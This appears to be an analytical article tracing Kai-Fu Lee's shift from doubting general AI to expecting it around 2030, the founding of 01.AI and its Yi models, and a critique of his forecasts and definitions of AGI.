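# Kai-Fu Lee's change of mind on general AI and the founding of 01.AI

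## Why Lee thought general AI was decades away, 2018 to 2021

Kai-Fu Lee is a Taiwanese computer scientist, author and investor. He finished a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988 with a speech-recognition system that, he told TIME in 2023, was the first in the world to handle a large vocabulary. He then held executive posts at Apple, Silicon Graphics and Microsoft, where he founded the laboratory now known as Microsoft Research Asia. He ran Google's business in China from 2005 to 2009, and in 2009 he set up Sinovation Ventures, a Beijing venture-capital firm that invests most in AI. Between 2018 and 2021, he argued in two books and many interviews that general AI was decades away and might never come. He reversed that view in 2023, the year he founded the AI company 01.AI.

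Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far beyond human ability. Narrow AI, such as a program that only plays Go, does one kind of task well but cannot apply what it learned to other kinds. Deep learning, the method behind most of AI's advances since about 2012, trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. The computer adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, until the network's outputs fit the examples. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict text and can then answer questions, write and code. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, it learns from a very large body of text. A shorter stage, fine-tuning, adapts it to particular uses.

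### What Lee forecast

Lee's first book in English, *AI Superpowers*, came out in 2018. In a passage quoted in AI and Faith's review, he wrote that nobody knew an algorithm for AGI or a clear engineering route to it. He thought it was "many decades, if not centuries" away and that people might never achieve it.

Lee's estimates varied. In late 2018, on The Jordan Harbinger Show's *What Every Human Being Should Know About AI Superpowers*, he said that no one could possibly know, that 20 years was unlikely and that 100 years was possible. In a talk at about the same time, transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*, he was "pretty confident" that AI would not reach human intelligence within twenty years. The CBS programme 60 Minutes broadcast his best-known answer in January 2019. In *Facial and emotional recognition; how one man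 is advancing artificial intelligence*, Scott Pelley asked when a machine would think like a human, and Lee answered that AGI would come "not within the next 30 years, and possibly never". In 2020, in Project Syndicate's *The Art of AI*, he said "the real thing" was still many decades away, repeating the book's wording almost exactly but leaving out its mention of centuries.

Lee's 2021 book *AI 2041*, written with the science-fiction author Chen Qiufan, makes separate claims about superintelligence and AGI. In a summary of the same title that he recorded for a book club, Lee said that AI would grow more capable but would not become superintelligent in 20 years. Someone could accept that and still expect AGI by 2030, but the book also makes a stronger claim. In a passage that readers copied out for Goodreads' *AI 2041 Quotes*, Lee asked whether deep learning would become AGI and answered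 that he did not believe it would by 2041.

Lee's meaning of AGI changed slightly between these statements. In 2020 he tied it to a list of intellectual abilities and treated humor, love and self-awareness as a further step, towards emotionally intelligent robots. In the 2021 passage, AGI meant matching human intelligence in every way, a much higher bar than doing most intellectual tasks as well as people, and emotions and consciousness were among the things AI still lacked.

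Lee hedged his predictions nearly every time. At the Council on Foreign Relations he compared AGI to human flight, which a responsible scientist a thousand years ago would have called impossible. He told Pelley that people had solved unsolved problems before, and told Project Syndicate that he could not guarantee the breakthroughs would not come. These hedges are hard to reconcile with his timelines. On the Harbinger show he said that anyone who offered a timeline was selling a book, too optimistic or ignorant of the subject. Yet within weeks of that interview he ruled out AGI for the next 30 years on television, which requires much of the same knowledge he said nobody had.

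Taken literally, Lee's forecasts rule out AGI before about 2039, 2041 or 2049, depending on the interview. None of those dates has passed, but most of the reasons he gave can already be checked.

### The argument from missing breakthroughs

Lee gave much the same argument throughout these years. It has four premises:

1. Current AI systems learn one domain at a time.
2. General intelligence requires abilities that such systems lack.
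3. Supplying those abilities will take many scientific breakthroughs, each about as large as deep learning.
4. Breakthroughs of that size are very rare.

Lee told the Council on Foreign Relations that deep learning works when there is a huge amount of data, the data comes from a single domain, and a computer can score the result, such as whether a game was won or a loan defaulted. On the Harbinger show, he said that a person can sometimes learn from five or ten samples, while a deep-learning system may need a billion. He said the trained system can then outperform almost any human, but only at that one task.

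In 2020, Lee gave Project Syndicate his fullest list of the abilities AI lacked: learning in several domains, learning independently of any domain, understanding natural language, commonsense reasoning, planning, and learning from a small number of examples. He said on the Harbinger show that these would take "10 to 20" breakthroughs, and in *AI 2041* he put the number at a dozen. He did not explain how he arrived at either figure.

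Lee thought breakthroughs were rare because he counted only one in the 62 years since the field began: deep learning, which he dated to 2008 or 2009. He saw the steady news about chess, Go, cancer diagnosis and self-driving cars as one algorithm spreading to many uses, not as new breakthroughs. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that electricity had also made many inventions possible, without an "electricity 2.0" ever taking over the Earth. He was responding to people who extrapolated from the pace of applications to predict a singularity, the supposed moment when machines suddenly outgrow human control.

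The premise that no breakthrough comparable to deep learning was on its way also supported the main thesis of *AI Superpowers*. If the science was more or less settled for now, data, speed and large numbers of competent engineers would matter more than a few brilliant researchers, and China was strong in all three. Lee's investments fit this view. In a December 2021 WIRED article, reposted in part in Climateer Investing's *Kai-Fu Lee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), he valued his firm's investments in about a dozen computer-vision companies at more than $20 billion. There is no sign that the investments led to the forecast, and Lee told the Council on Foreign Relations that the premise "may very well be wrong". But an investor who believed it had a good reason to fund applications and leave basic research to others.

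Lee's other reason for doubt was a view about human nature. When Pelley asked what was so insurmountable, Lee said that he believed in the sanctity of the soul, and that neural networks and algorithms could not explain human love and compassion. He did not mention breakthroughs. He connected this view with his treatment for advanced lymphoma, diagnosed in 2013, which had persuaded him that love mattered more than work. The view cannot support a forecast of thirty years or any other period, because if no computation can produce love, a machine that loves will never exist. It also has little bearing on AGI defined by intellectual tasks, since a system could write sound legal briefs without being able to love. Nothing since 2018 has confirmed or refuted it.

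### How the premises held up

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2019, Fridman, an AI researcher, asked Lee whether machine learning could lead to a system that holds a real conversation. Lee said it was hard to imagine "purely machine learning approaches" producing a full conversation across arbitrary domains, and he considered the problem as hard as building a car that drives itself anywhere. He thought the learned system would have to be combined with something closer to human analysis and planning, and that nobody had yet shown how to do this.

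OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, less than four years later. It was an LLM that OpenAI had pretrained on text and then tuned on sample answers and ratings from people. Both stages are machine learning, and no engineer wrote rules for the subjects it could discuss. Early versions made many errors, but they could converse across arbitrary domains, so Lee was wrong on this point.

In autumn 2021, in his second interview on The Jordan Harbinger Show, Lee described GPT-3, the LLM that OpenAI had released in 2020, and similar systems from Google. A single network trained on all the text its makers could find could write a limerick about Elon Musk in the style of Dr. Seuss, though nobody had programmed it with any concept of limericks, Musk or Seuss. Lee said that five years earlier he had not expected this to work so well. He compared pretraining to the way small children pick up language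 before school and then use it to learn arithmetic or history.

That description contradicts the premise that AI learns one domain at a time. Yet in the book summary of the same year, Lee said that AI "learns one problem at a time", and in *How AI Will Completely Change the Way We Live* (Lee, 2021), an excerpt from *AI 2041*, he located its power in "single-domain tasks". The most likely explanation is that he saw pretraining as a cheaper way to build narrow products. In the WIRED article, he complained that older language software needed fresh data and painstaking tuning for every use, such as a bank's chatbot or a voice assistant. Now a company could fine-tune one giant model for each use. He expected the business to grow larger than computer vision, and his firm was already investing in it. He did not conclude that the giant model already worked in many domains before any fine-tuning.

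Lee came closest to that conclusion in *How AI Will Advance In The Next Two Decades*, an interview with Nathan Gardels, the editor of Noema magazine. When Gardels raised the objection that such machines do not understand anything, Lee answered that GPT-3 had "some notion of context", since predicting the next sentence of a book requires knowing which earlier words matter. He added that the method kept improving with more data and computing power. But earlier in the interview he had said that "we may never reach a true artificial general intelligence" unless researchers found ways to make AI smarter without simply adding more data and computing power.

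The six abilities on the 2020 list offer a way to check how far that limit held. Four came mostly from pretraining larger networks on more text: learning in several domains, learning independently of domain, understanding language, and a good deal of common sense. The transformer, the network design that made this practical, dates from 2017, before any of Lee's forecasts. Learning from few examples came partly the same way. Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) that GPT-3 could do a new task from a handful of examples in its prompt, with no further training, and that larger models did this better. Learning an unfamiliar environment by acting in it took longer. When the ARC Prize Foundation published the test *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and the leading models scored under 1 percent. By November,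 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79 percent, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

Lee's doubt about scale is most justified on planning. Models trained only by pretraining wrote fluently but lost track of long problems. Much of the improvement came after developers added reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens the ones that succeed. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first widely used model to work through problems at length as a result of such training. Models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. More text was not enough, as Lee suspected, but reinforcement learning was already decades old, and DeepMind had used it in AlphaGo, the Go program whose 2016 victory Lee often cited.

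At the Council on Foreign Relations, the investor Esther Dyson asked Lee how far the field had come towards machines that could reason by analogy and grasp relationships. Lee divided researchers into two groups. The first tweaked and combined deep learning, transfer learning (reusing what a network learned on one task for another) and reinforcement learning, and the big companies had hired many of them away from universities. The second had remained in universities and was pursuing common sense, full language understanding and general intelligence. He expected the next big thing to come from this second group, but the abilities it was pursuing later came largely from the methods the first group was using.

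*AI 2041* has a different list: creativity, strategic thinking, reasoning, counterfactual thinking, emotions and consciousness. There is now little room for doubt about reasoning. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes how an internal Claude model, with no human input, found the core of an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture about how hard a basic logic problem is. Finding it was also creative by any ordinary standard. Lee's narrower point to Fridman, that a human must find and pose a problem before an AI can work on it, holds up better, since people had posed this one long before. There is still no agreed test for emotions or consciousness.

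Lee's date for AGI depended on how many breakthroughs it would need. At one breakthrough in 62 years, ten would take about 620 years, so Lee was already assuming a much faster pace when he allowed that a century might be enough. A single event gives only a rough estimate of the rate. If breakthroughs arrive independently and at a steady rate, the usual 95 percent interval for a count of one runs from about 0.025 to 5.6, or from one breakthrough every 2,400 years to one every 11. Even the fastest of these rates would bring fewer than two breakthroughs in twenty years, on average. If AGI really needed ten, Lee was right to call twenty years unlikely, despite the uncertainty about the historical rate.

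The weak point in Lee's argument was his estimate that general AI required ten breakthroughs. He reasoned as if every missing ability, or nearly every one, required its own discovery, but pretraining supplied several at once. If the transformer, large-scale pretraining, tuning on human ratings and reinforcement learning for reasoning all count as breakthroughs, Lee could still be right that many were needed, but four came between 2017 and 2024, so they were not rare. Lee's own texts are hard to reconcile on this point. In the WIRED article, he recalled that he had considered it "a major breakthrough" when language systems from Microsoft and Alibaba beat people at a reading-comprehension test, which he dated there to 2019. But *AI 2041*, published three months before that article, still counted only one breakthrough in the past sixty years.

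He also knew that experts could overestimate how long AI advances would take. In 2018, he told the Harbinger show that experts had said a machine able to beat the best Go players was at least 20 years away, and then AlphaGo did it.

In 2021, Lee called the obsession with AGI narcissistic because it treated human beings as the gold standard. He predicted that AI would beat people at a growing number of tasks while staying worse at many others. This part of his position describes the models of 2026 fairly accurately, although they now beat people at many of the tasks he had reserved for humans.

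### Great disruption without general AI

Lee expected AI to disrupt work even though he thought AGI was distant. He told Pelley that AI would displace about 40 percent of the world's jobs within 15 years, but when Pelley repeated the figure he corrected himself: "I would say displaceable." He then said it might take 25 years. *AI Superpowers*, in a line quoted by Mal Warwick on Books, estimated that it would be technically possible to automate 40 to 50 percent of jobs in the United States within ten to twenty years. In IEEE Spectrum's *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis*, the estimate was about half the world's jobs in 15, 20 or 30 years. All these estimates were about what machines would be able to do, and Lee expected actual job losses to be lower.

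Lee thought narrow AI was enough to displace many workers because most jobs consist of repeating a task that a computer can optimise. He leaned towards the high end of published estimates of job losses, which by his account ran from 9 to about 46 percent, because he thought economists counted only one-for-one replacements, such as a robot for a cashier, and missed changes to whole industries. His example at the Council on Foreign Relations was a lending app his firm had funded, which decided on a loan in about two seconds and had fewer defaults than a bank. If it spread, it would eliminate the job of loan officer altogether. He told Fridman that routine office work would go before factory work, since replacing a clerk takes only software while replacing an assembly-line worker takes a dexterous robot. Drivers would follow in 15 to 20 years. He expected creative and strategic work to be safe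 for much longer, along with work that depends on human warmth, such as nursing, teaching and therapy.

Employment figures cannot show whether Lee was right, even after his 15 years end in 2034, because a job can be displaceable while someone still holds it. Tests of AI's ability come closer to what he meant. For *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent. Thirteen months later, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its newest model. This is close to Lee's 40 percent only by coincidence, since the index counts projects rather than jobs and leaves out the drivers, cooks and waiters in his estimate. Still, Lee's forecast, which sounded extreme in 2019, now looks reasonable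 for work done at a computer.

Lee's reasons have held up less well than his number. The systems behind that jump are general models rather than the single-task optimisers he described, and they also do non-routine work. In his summary of *AI 2041*, Lee listed programming AI and robots among the advanced jobs that AI would create, but AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

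## AI 2.0 and the founding of 01.AI, 2023 to 2024

In September 2023, two years after *AI 2041* came out, Lee told TIME that "by some measures, we've already achieved" AGI, and that by other measures it was "within grasp". The magazine defined AGI as technology that can do most cognitive tasks better than a human. No system came close to that in 2023, and two years later the best AI agents still failed nearly all the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Lee did not say which measures he meant, so the first half of his claim is hard to assess.

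The change meant giving up the premise that AI learns one domain at a time. Lee came closest to explaining why about two years after ChatGPT's release, in the People's Daily interview *人民日报专访李开复*. He said that by general intelligence he meant a computer's ability to understand every field of human knowledge, as a university student can, and quickly study a new subject in depth. He thought ChatGPT was the first system to show this. But in 2021 he had already described GPT-3 as learning from all kinds of text at once, so the breadth was not new to him. He also did not say whether the ten or more missing breakthroughs had happened, or whether he had been wrong to think AGI needed them.

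He also reached that view later than the founding of his company might suggest. On 14 March 2023 he gave a talk at the Beijing headquarters of his venture firm. According to Sinovation Ventures, he closed by saying that the new models did not mean AGI had arrived, and that they could not fully copy human creativity, strategic thinking, common sense across fields, self-awareness, empathy or love. This list is close to the one in *AI 2041* but omits reasoning and counterfactual thinking. OpenAI released GPT-4 within hours of the talk, which may have helped change his mind by September. He announced his start-up within days of the talk, so he made his public case for founding it before his public claim about AGI.

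### The platform argument

Lee made that case in terms of AI 1.0 and AI 2.0. AI 1.0 was his name for the era of computer vision, when each task needed its own model and companies had to pay people to collect and label separate data for it. In the March talk, Lee blamed this for years of losses at most AI 1.0 companies. He was also describing his own portfolio, since Sinovation had backed ten such companies that reached valuations of $1 billion.

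In AI 2.0, a developer trains one large model on unlabelled data and then adapts it to many tasks. Lee asked his audience to imagine an AI that reads nine chapters of a book, guesses the tenth and compares its guess with the real text. After more than ten million books, it has a foundation that works across fields.

Lee argued that if one model serves many tasks, a new application no longer needs its own data and training, so it costs less to build. TechNode (2023) reported that he expected costs to fall almost to zero. Companies in every field could then rewrite their existing software. A writer, for example, would describe the document they wanted instead of typing it. The model would be a platform, as Windows was for the personal computer and Android for the phone. Lee said the opportunity would be ten times that of the mobile internet.

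None of these steps requires AGI. In February 2024, at The Economic Club of New York (2024), Lee introduced the business case by "forgetting all about the AGI and the science fiction elements". He had explained how flawed models could make money in a May 2023 speech, covered in Pandaily's *“AI First” Applications are the Favorites of the Future, Says Kai-Fu Lee* (2023). A lawyer must still check an AI's draft, he said, but a player will not mind if a game character's beard is slightly too long. Lee had already taken the first of these steps in his 2021 WIRED article, when he still thought AGI was decades away.

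The tenfold figure is harder to separate from AGI. In March 2023, Lee described three stages: people working alongside AI, then automation where errors are tolerable, such as in advertising and games, and then full automation, including AI doctors and teachers. The first two stages need only a broad, fairly reliable model, but a model that could replace professionals in most fields would count as AGI under most definitions. Lee did not show how he arrived at the figure or how much of it depended on the third stage.

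Lee's timetable for applications also shifted. In the May 2023 speech he said that practical uses were unlikely for three to five years. A year later he expected 2024 to be "explosive" for them in China, and he later changed the year to 2025. According to Fortune (2023), Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, said in November 2023 that neither China nor the United States had yet produced the best "AI-native" applications, and he thought China was building too many competing models. Baidu had its own model and would have gained from fewer rivals, but Li was right about the applications at the time. The rewriting has since gone furthest in programming.

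A larger problem is that the platform argument does not by itself justify founding 01.AI, because a platform can be enormous without rewarding a start-up that tries to build one. Windows made Microsoft rich because it had few serious competitors, whereas dozens of Chinese companies were training similar models in 2023. Lee recognised part of this problem in his March talk, when he warned that the cost of computing power would favour the technology giants and make it hard for start-ups to produce competitive models.

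### How 01.AI began

Accounts date the company's founding to March, May or July 2023 because they count from different events. Lee announced the project and began recruiting in the second half of March. The May date falls within the three months of preparation before the company started operations in June. The company made its name and website public in July. March is the best date for the decision to found the company, and July for its public launch.

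The launch statement by Sinovation Ventures (2023) contains Lee's fullest reasons for training models from scratch. According to the statement, open models from abroad could not match the best private ones, and their owners could withdraw them, raise prices or restrict access by region. A company that relied on them would also let someone else set the limits of its products. This is a good argument for China to have its own models, but Alibaba or Baidu could have supplied them. Lee answered that a focused start-up could move faster than a giant, as OpenAI had. But OpenAI had billions of dollars from Microsoft by then.

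Lee called large language models a historic opportunity that China "cannot miss". He also had personal reasons. The launch statement quoted his application to Carnegie Mellon from some forty years earlier, in which he described AI as the last mile in humanity's effort to understand itself. In a Bloomberg interview, republished by The Edge Singapore as *AI pioneer Kai-Fu Lee builds US$1 bil startup in eight months*, he said he had often wondered whether he would live to see AI fulfil its promise, until he saw the latest models. The launch statement also invited people with "faith" in AGI to join the company and hasten AGI's arrival.

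Lee became chief executive while continuing to run Sinovation, and 01.AI borrowed money from the venture firm to stockpile Nvidia chips before American export controls tightened. "We basically bet the farm," he told Bloomberg. Liao (2023), in *Kaifu Lee’s 01.AI Becomes Unicorn, Debuts ChatGPT-Like Model, Report Says*, put the company's debts at tens of millions of dollars before a funding round led by Alibaba's cloud business. That round, which 01.AI disclosed in November 2023, valued the company at more than $1 billion. By then it employed over 100 people. The borrowing shows that Lee was serious about training models, but not that he believed in AGI, since he would have needed the chips just as much if he believed only in the platform argument.

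By May 2024, 01.AI was about to close the second part of a $250 million round, and its stated aims were at their most ambitious. That month, Lee told LatePost, a Chinese business outlet, that he wanted to build the Microsoft of the AGI era, a trillion-dollar company. His interviewer reminded him of this in January 2025, in a conversation translated as Wallstreetcn's *In conversation with Kai-Fu Lee* (2025). According to KrASIA, Huang Wenhao, who ran model training at 01.AI, described the scaling law as a guiding principle on the way to AGI. A scaling law is the observed pattern that a model's prediction error falls predictably as computing power, data and model size grow.

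Lee spoke more modestly about strategy that spring. In March he said that too many AI companies were run by researchers who only wanted to make a great model, and that this "science fair phase needs to end", as Hetzner (2024) reported in *Leading China VC Kai-Fu Lee warns an investor reckoning is coming*. In May he told Bloomberg's Saritha Rai (2024), in *China is still waiting for its ‘ChatGPT moment’*, that 01.AI would be "steps behind" when OpenAI released GPT-5, and that it was concentrating on making AI affordable. He was launching Wanzhi, a free assistant for documents, spreadsheets and slides. The plan for "the Microsoft of the AGI era" seems to have been more about building software like Microsoft's than about AGI.

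### The Yi models

01.AI released its first models in November 2023. The larger, Yi-34B, had 34 billion parameters and was open-weight, meaning anyone could download and adapt it. The technical report *Yi* (2024) explains that the company chose this size so that a compressed version would fit on a single high-end gaming graphics card. To make up for the small size, the company trained the model on 3.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English and Chinese text, about three times the amount that makes the best use of a fixed training budget. The extra training raised the initial cost but gave users a better model that was still cheap to run.

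The first version could take in about 4,000 tokens at once. The second could take in 200,000, enough for a long book, after a relatively small amount of further training on long documents. Further training raised the score from 89.3 to 99.8 percent on a test of finding one planted sentence in a long text.

Yi-34B ranked first among pretrained models on the open-model leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, it scored 76.3 percent, against 69.7 for the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 and 83.0 for GPT-4. It beat GPT-4 on Chinese examinations but was far behind on mathematics (40.8 against 66.1) and programming (32.1 against 65.3). The engineers had left most specialist mathematics and code out of the pretraining data, expecting to add those skills later.

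A smaller experiment in *Yi* tested learning from a few examples, one of the abilities Lee had said in 2020 that AI lacked. The engineers gave models several examples of a hidden formula, a weighted sum, and asked them to predict the next result. Yi-34B did well when the formula had two weights. With five, only two larger models, Mixtral and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, often got the exact answer. Lee's own company now had evidence that this ability improved with size, though the evidence was weak on its own because the test was narrow and the models also differed in their training data.

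Soon after the release, developers noticed that Yi-34B had the same architecture as Meta's LLaMA models, with two components renamed, and complained that 01.AI had not given Meta proper credit. 01.AI replied on its page on the code-sharing site GitHub, *Building the Next Generation of Open-Source and Bilingual LLMs*, that Yi used LLaMA's architecture but not its weights, or trained parameters. It argued that most open models shared this architecture and that data and training methods set them apart. 01.AI now thanks the LLaMA community on the page, and *Yi* acknowledges that the code was based on Meta's.

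Yi-34B's published dimensions support 01.AI's claim that the weights were its own. The model has a vocabulary of 64,000 tokens, twice that of the LLaMA models available at the time, and its layers are a different width from any of theirs, so 01.AI could not simply have copied Meta's weights. 01.AI did the expensive part, pretraining, itself, but it started from an American design, so the complaint about credit was fair. The complaint was also awkward for a company that had announced four months earlier that it was taking the hardest road by developing its own models, and had warned against relying on foreign ones.

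The next flagship, Yi-Large, came out in May 2024. It had more than 100 billion parameters, and 01.AI kept its weights private. Developers paid $2.50 per million tokens they sent to the model and $12 per million it produced. On 20 May it ranked seventh on Chatbot Arena, according to Wenxuecity (2024). Chatbot Arena users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the votes produce a rating like those used in chess.

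Yi-Lightning followed in October. It is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that it uses only a few of its network's many specialised parts for each token, which makes it faster and cheaper to run. Lee said it cost about 14 cents per million tokens, one-thirtieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4o. 01.AI's price had therefore fallen by more than 90% in five months. The drop supports the platform argument's claim about falling costs, but it also meant that the company earned far less for each token it sold.

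As 01.AI reported in the *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024), the model entered Chatbot Arena in sixth place with a rating of 1287, against 1285 for the May version of GPT-4o. A two-point lead means that voters would be expected to prefer Yi-Lightning about 50.3 percent of the time, which is effectively a tie. Yi-34B's chat version had been 133 points behind GPT-4 Turbo in December 2023, enough to lose about two comparisons in three. Fixed tests gave a less flattering picture of Yi-Lightning than the votes did (scores in percent, as 01.AI reported them):

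| Test | Yi-Large (preview) | Yi-Lightning | GPT-4o (May 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 43.8 | 50.9 | 51.9 | 57.8 |
| MATH, competition problems | 62.6 | 76.4 | 76.0 | 74.0 |
| HumanEval, short programs | 75.6 | 83.5 | 90.5 | 88.3 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 79.3 | 81.9 | 87.6 | 88.5 |

Yi-Lightning led only in mathematics, and narrowly. Its engineers thought the difference came from tuning the model more to please human judges than to score well on benchmarks. That was sensible for a commercial product, but it makes the Arena ranking a poor guide to how well the model could reason.

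At the launch, covered in TMTPost's *Top LLMs in China and the U.S. Only 5 Months Apart* (2024), Lee promised that 01.AI would never abandon pretraining. He put the gap between the best Chinese and American models at five months, roughly the age of the GPT-4o version that Yi-Lightning had matched. Measuring the gap this way shows how quickly a company can follow, which is easier than leading. Lee made a similar point in a later interview with NetEase, comparing AI to the moon landing. He said the first success is the hardest, and proof that a route exists makes the next attempt much easier. By then he put the average gap at about six months, though he thought it might have widened to twelve.

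The Yi models are now well behind the leading American and Chinese models. Yi-Lightning failed almost a quarter of the competition problems in the MATH benchmark, while the strongest models of 2026 settle open questions in mathematics and computer science. Lee explained in an interview republished by Tencent News that 01.AI now builds its products by adapting other companies' open models.

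## Lee's AGI dates, definitions and views of risk since 2023

Lee's early forecasts were about when AGI would not arrive, but in December 2024 he called an estimate that it would arrive "around 2030" quite reliable. He was speaking at a conference run by the news outlet TMTPost, according to the transcript published by Sun (2024) in *AGI Likely to Occur in Seven Years, Says 01.Ai Founder Lee*. In October 2025 he defined AGI as "AI doing 90% of tasks better than 90% of humans", as Goldfisher reported in *Kai-Fu Lee Says 2026 Will Be the Year of AI Agents*. By August 2026 he was stressing what AI lacked, saying that it outperformed people at "left brain" work but had no "right brain", meaning intuition and creativity, according to Beijing Daily's *When AI Is Smarter Than Humans, What Can Humans Still Do?* (2026).

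| Date and place | What Lee said | What he meant by AGI | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, *AI Superpowers* | "many decades, if not centuries" away, perhaps never | Broad human-level ability | Mid-century or later |
| Late 2018, interviews | Unlikely within 20 years; 100 years possible | Human intelligence | After about 2039 |
| January 2019, 60 Minutes | "not within the next 30 years, and possibly never" | Thinking like a human | After 2049 |
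| 2020, Project Syndicate | "many decades away" | Six intellectual abilities, without emotions | Mid-century or later |
| 2021, *AI 2041* | Not by 2041 | Matching human intelligence in every way | After 2041 |
| March 2023, Beijing talk | Not here yet | Not defined; AI still lacked creativity, self-awareness and love | None |
| September 2023, TIME | Achieved "by some measures" | Measures not named | 2023 or soon after |
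| February 2024, Economic Club of New York | OpenAI "was proven right" that predicting words could lead to AGI | Not defined | Already emerging |
| Around the end of 2024, People's Daily | ChatGPT was the first system to show it | Understanding every field, as a student can | 2022 |
| December 2024, TMTPost | "around 2030", or in seven years | AI that can do more than people, but perhaps not everything | 2030 or 2031 |
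| October 2025, TED AI | Gave a definition | 90 percent of tasks, better than 90 percent of people | None reported |
| August 2026, Peking University | AI has no "right brain" | Not defined | None |

Lee's dates for AGI do not move steadily closer. Around the end of 2024, he told People's Daily that ChatGPT already had general intelligence and told TMTPost to expect AGI around 2030. Because he gave both answers at about the same time, the eight-year gap between them comes from his using the same term for two different things, not from new evidence.

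Lee's forecasts in 2026 have mostly been about companies. In July he said AI would transform financial reporting and management at large companies within a year, and that companies which failed to adapt could be obsolete within three years, according to Caixin's *Kai-Fu Lee Says AI Will Soon Reshape Corporate Reporting and Management* (2026). His new book, *AI Native*, is a guide to rebuilding companies around AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions.

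In a Bloomberg interview, summarised in 凤凰网's *李开复：中国AI将赢得全球覆盖战，靠开源和极致效率* (2026), Lee said AI could now handle tasks ten times as long as it could a year earlier. If AI can now do software tasks that take about one working day, three more years of growth at that rate would bring the length to 1,000 working days, or about four years of work. The trend may not last, but if it does, we should expect something close to AGI, at least in software, by about 2029.

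### The 2030 estimate

Lee gave the 2030 date when Zhao Hejuan, TMTPost's chief executive, asked him about claims that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 meant AGI had already arrived. He attributed the date to Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends. By his account, Epoch had compared GPT-2 with GPT-4, concluded that another improvement of that size would produce AGI, and estimated that this would happen around 2030. Sun wrote in the headline and summary that Lee expected AGI in seven years, which would be late 2031. That figure is not in the transcript, which TMTPost edited for brevity.

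The one-year difference matters much less than Lee's reliance on Epoch, because the Epoch report he seems to have meant does not forecast AGI. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024) estimated how large a training run could be by the end of the decade, given limits on electrical power, chip production and training data, and the delays that arise as a run spreads over more chips. Epoch concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations would probably be feasible by 2030. That is roughly 10,000 times its estimate for GPT-4, which had itself used roughly 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-2. The 2030 date comes from the growth rate of training runs, which was about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 10,000-fold increase takes between six and seven years from GPT-4's release in 2023.

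Getting from there to AGI by 2030 takes three more steps:

1. Some developer will actually pay for a run that large.
2. The run will improve the model about as much as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 did.
3. An improvement of that size, starting from GPT-4, is enough for AGI.

Scaling laws give the second step some support, since multiplying computing power by a given factor has tended to cut prediction error by a similar proportion each time. But lower prediction error is not the same as greater ability, and Lee had said earlier in the same conversation that returns to scale were shrinking. He could answer that reasoning models offered a second way to improve, and he did say that the two together provided a path to AGI. That is a reasonable argument for expecting AGI, but it doesn't support 2030 over 2027 or 2035.

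The third step is the weakest. The jump from GPT-2, which could barely keep a paragraph coherent, to GPT-4, which could pass many professional exams, was large, but nobody has shown that AGI is one more such jump away rather than half a jump or three. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a similar argument in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) and reached a date of 2027. Lee said that GPT-6 or GPT-7 would have to make the jump. OpenAI has since released models called GPT-6, but the name does not show that the jump has happened, because a company can give it to a model of any size.

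So AGI in 2030 does not follow from Epoch's report, although the date may turn out to be about right. Lee's record on timing is another reason to treat the date loosely. At TED AI, the journalist Steven Levy teased him for predicting that speech transcription would match people within five years, then making the same prediction five years later. Lee repeatedly gave Bill Gates the same five-year estimate, according to the summary of his interview with the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, *Machine Learning and Speech Recognition with Kai-Fu Lee* (2026). After these overly optimistic estimates, he was too pessimistic about language models.

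### Ninety percent of tasks

The definition Lee gave at TED AI is easier to test than "matching human intelligence in every way", but much weaker. Suppose that a fair list of human tasks has 1,000 entries, and that people do 920 of them often enough to leave plenty of records. A developer trains a model on those records until it beats 90 percent of people at each of the 920. The model fails at all of the other 80 tasks, which leave almost no records. These include taking over a workshop whose owner never wrote anything down, learning a newly invented game from three rounds, and running a year-long project whose goals keep changing.

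This model passes Lee's test with 92 percent, yet it cannot learn from a few examples, learn a field for which it has no data, or plan far ahead. Lee told Project Syndicate in 2020 that an AGI would need six abilities, including these three. They matter more than their 8 percent share of the list implies, because people use them to acquire all their other skills. A person who failed the same 80 tasks could learn to do many of them within weeks.

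Real models somewhat resembled this example in March 2026, when they did well on professional exams but failed almost completely on ARC-AGI-3. They have since improved rapidly on that test, which suggests that the example shows a flaw in the definition rather than a permanent limit of the technology.

Whether a model meets the definition also depends on which humans it is compared with. Fewer than one person in a hundred can read a chest X-ray, so a model that reads them badly still does better than 99 percent of people, but it would have to be excellent to do better than 90 percent of radiologists. For most work done at a computer, the best models of 2026 may already meet the definition if the comparison is with all people, but probably not if it is with professionals, since Anthropic's newest model still fell short of the professional on most projects in the Remote Labor Index. A language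 model also cannot meet the definition if more than a tenth of human tasks need hands, and Lee said in August 2026 that robots were not yet nearly as capable as AI models.

Passing also does not mean that a model could replace most workers. If a model can do 90 percent of tasks and its failures fall at random, there is only a 12 percent chance that it can do every task in a job made up of 20 different tasks.

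### New evidence or a weaker definition

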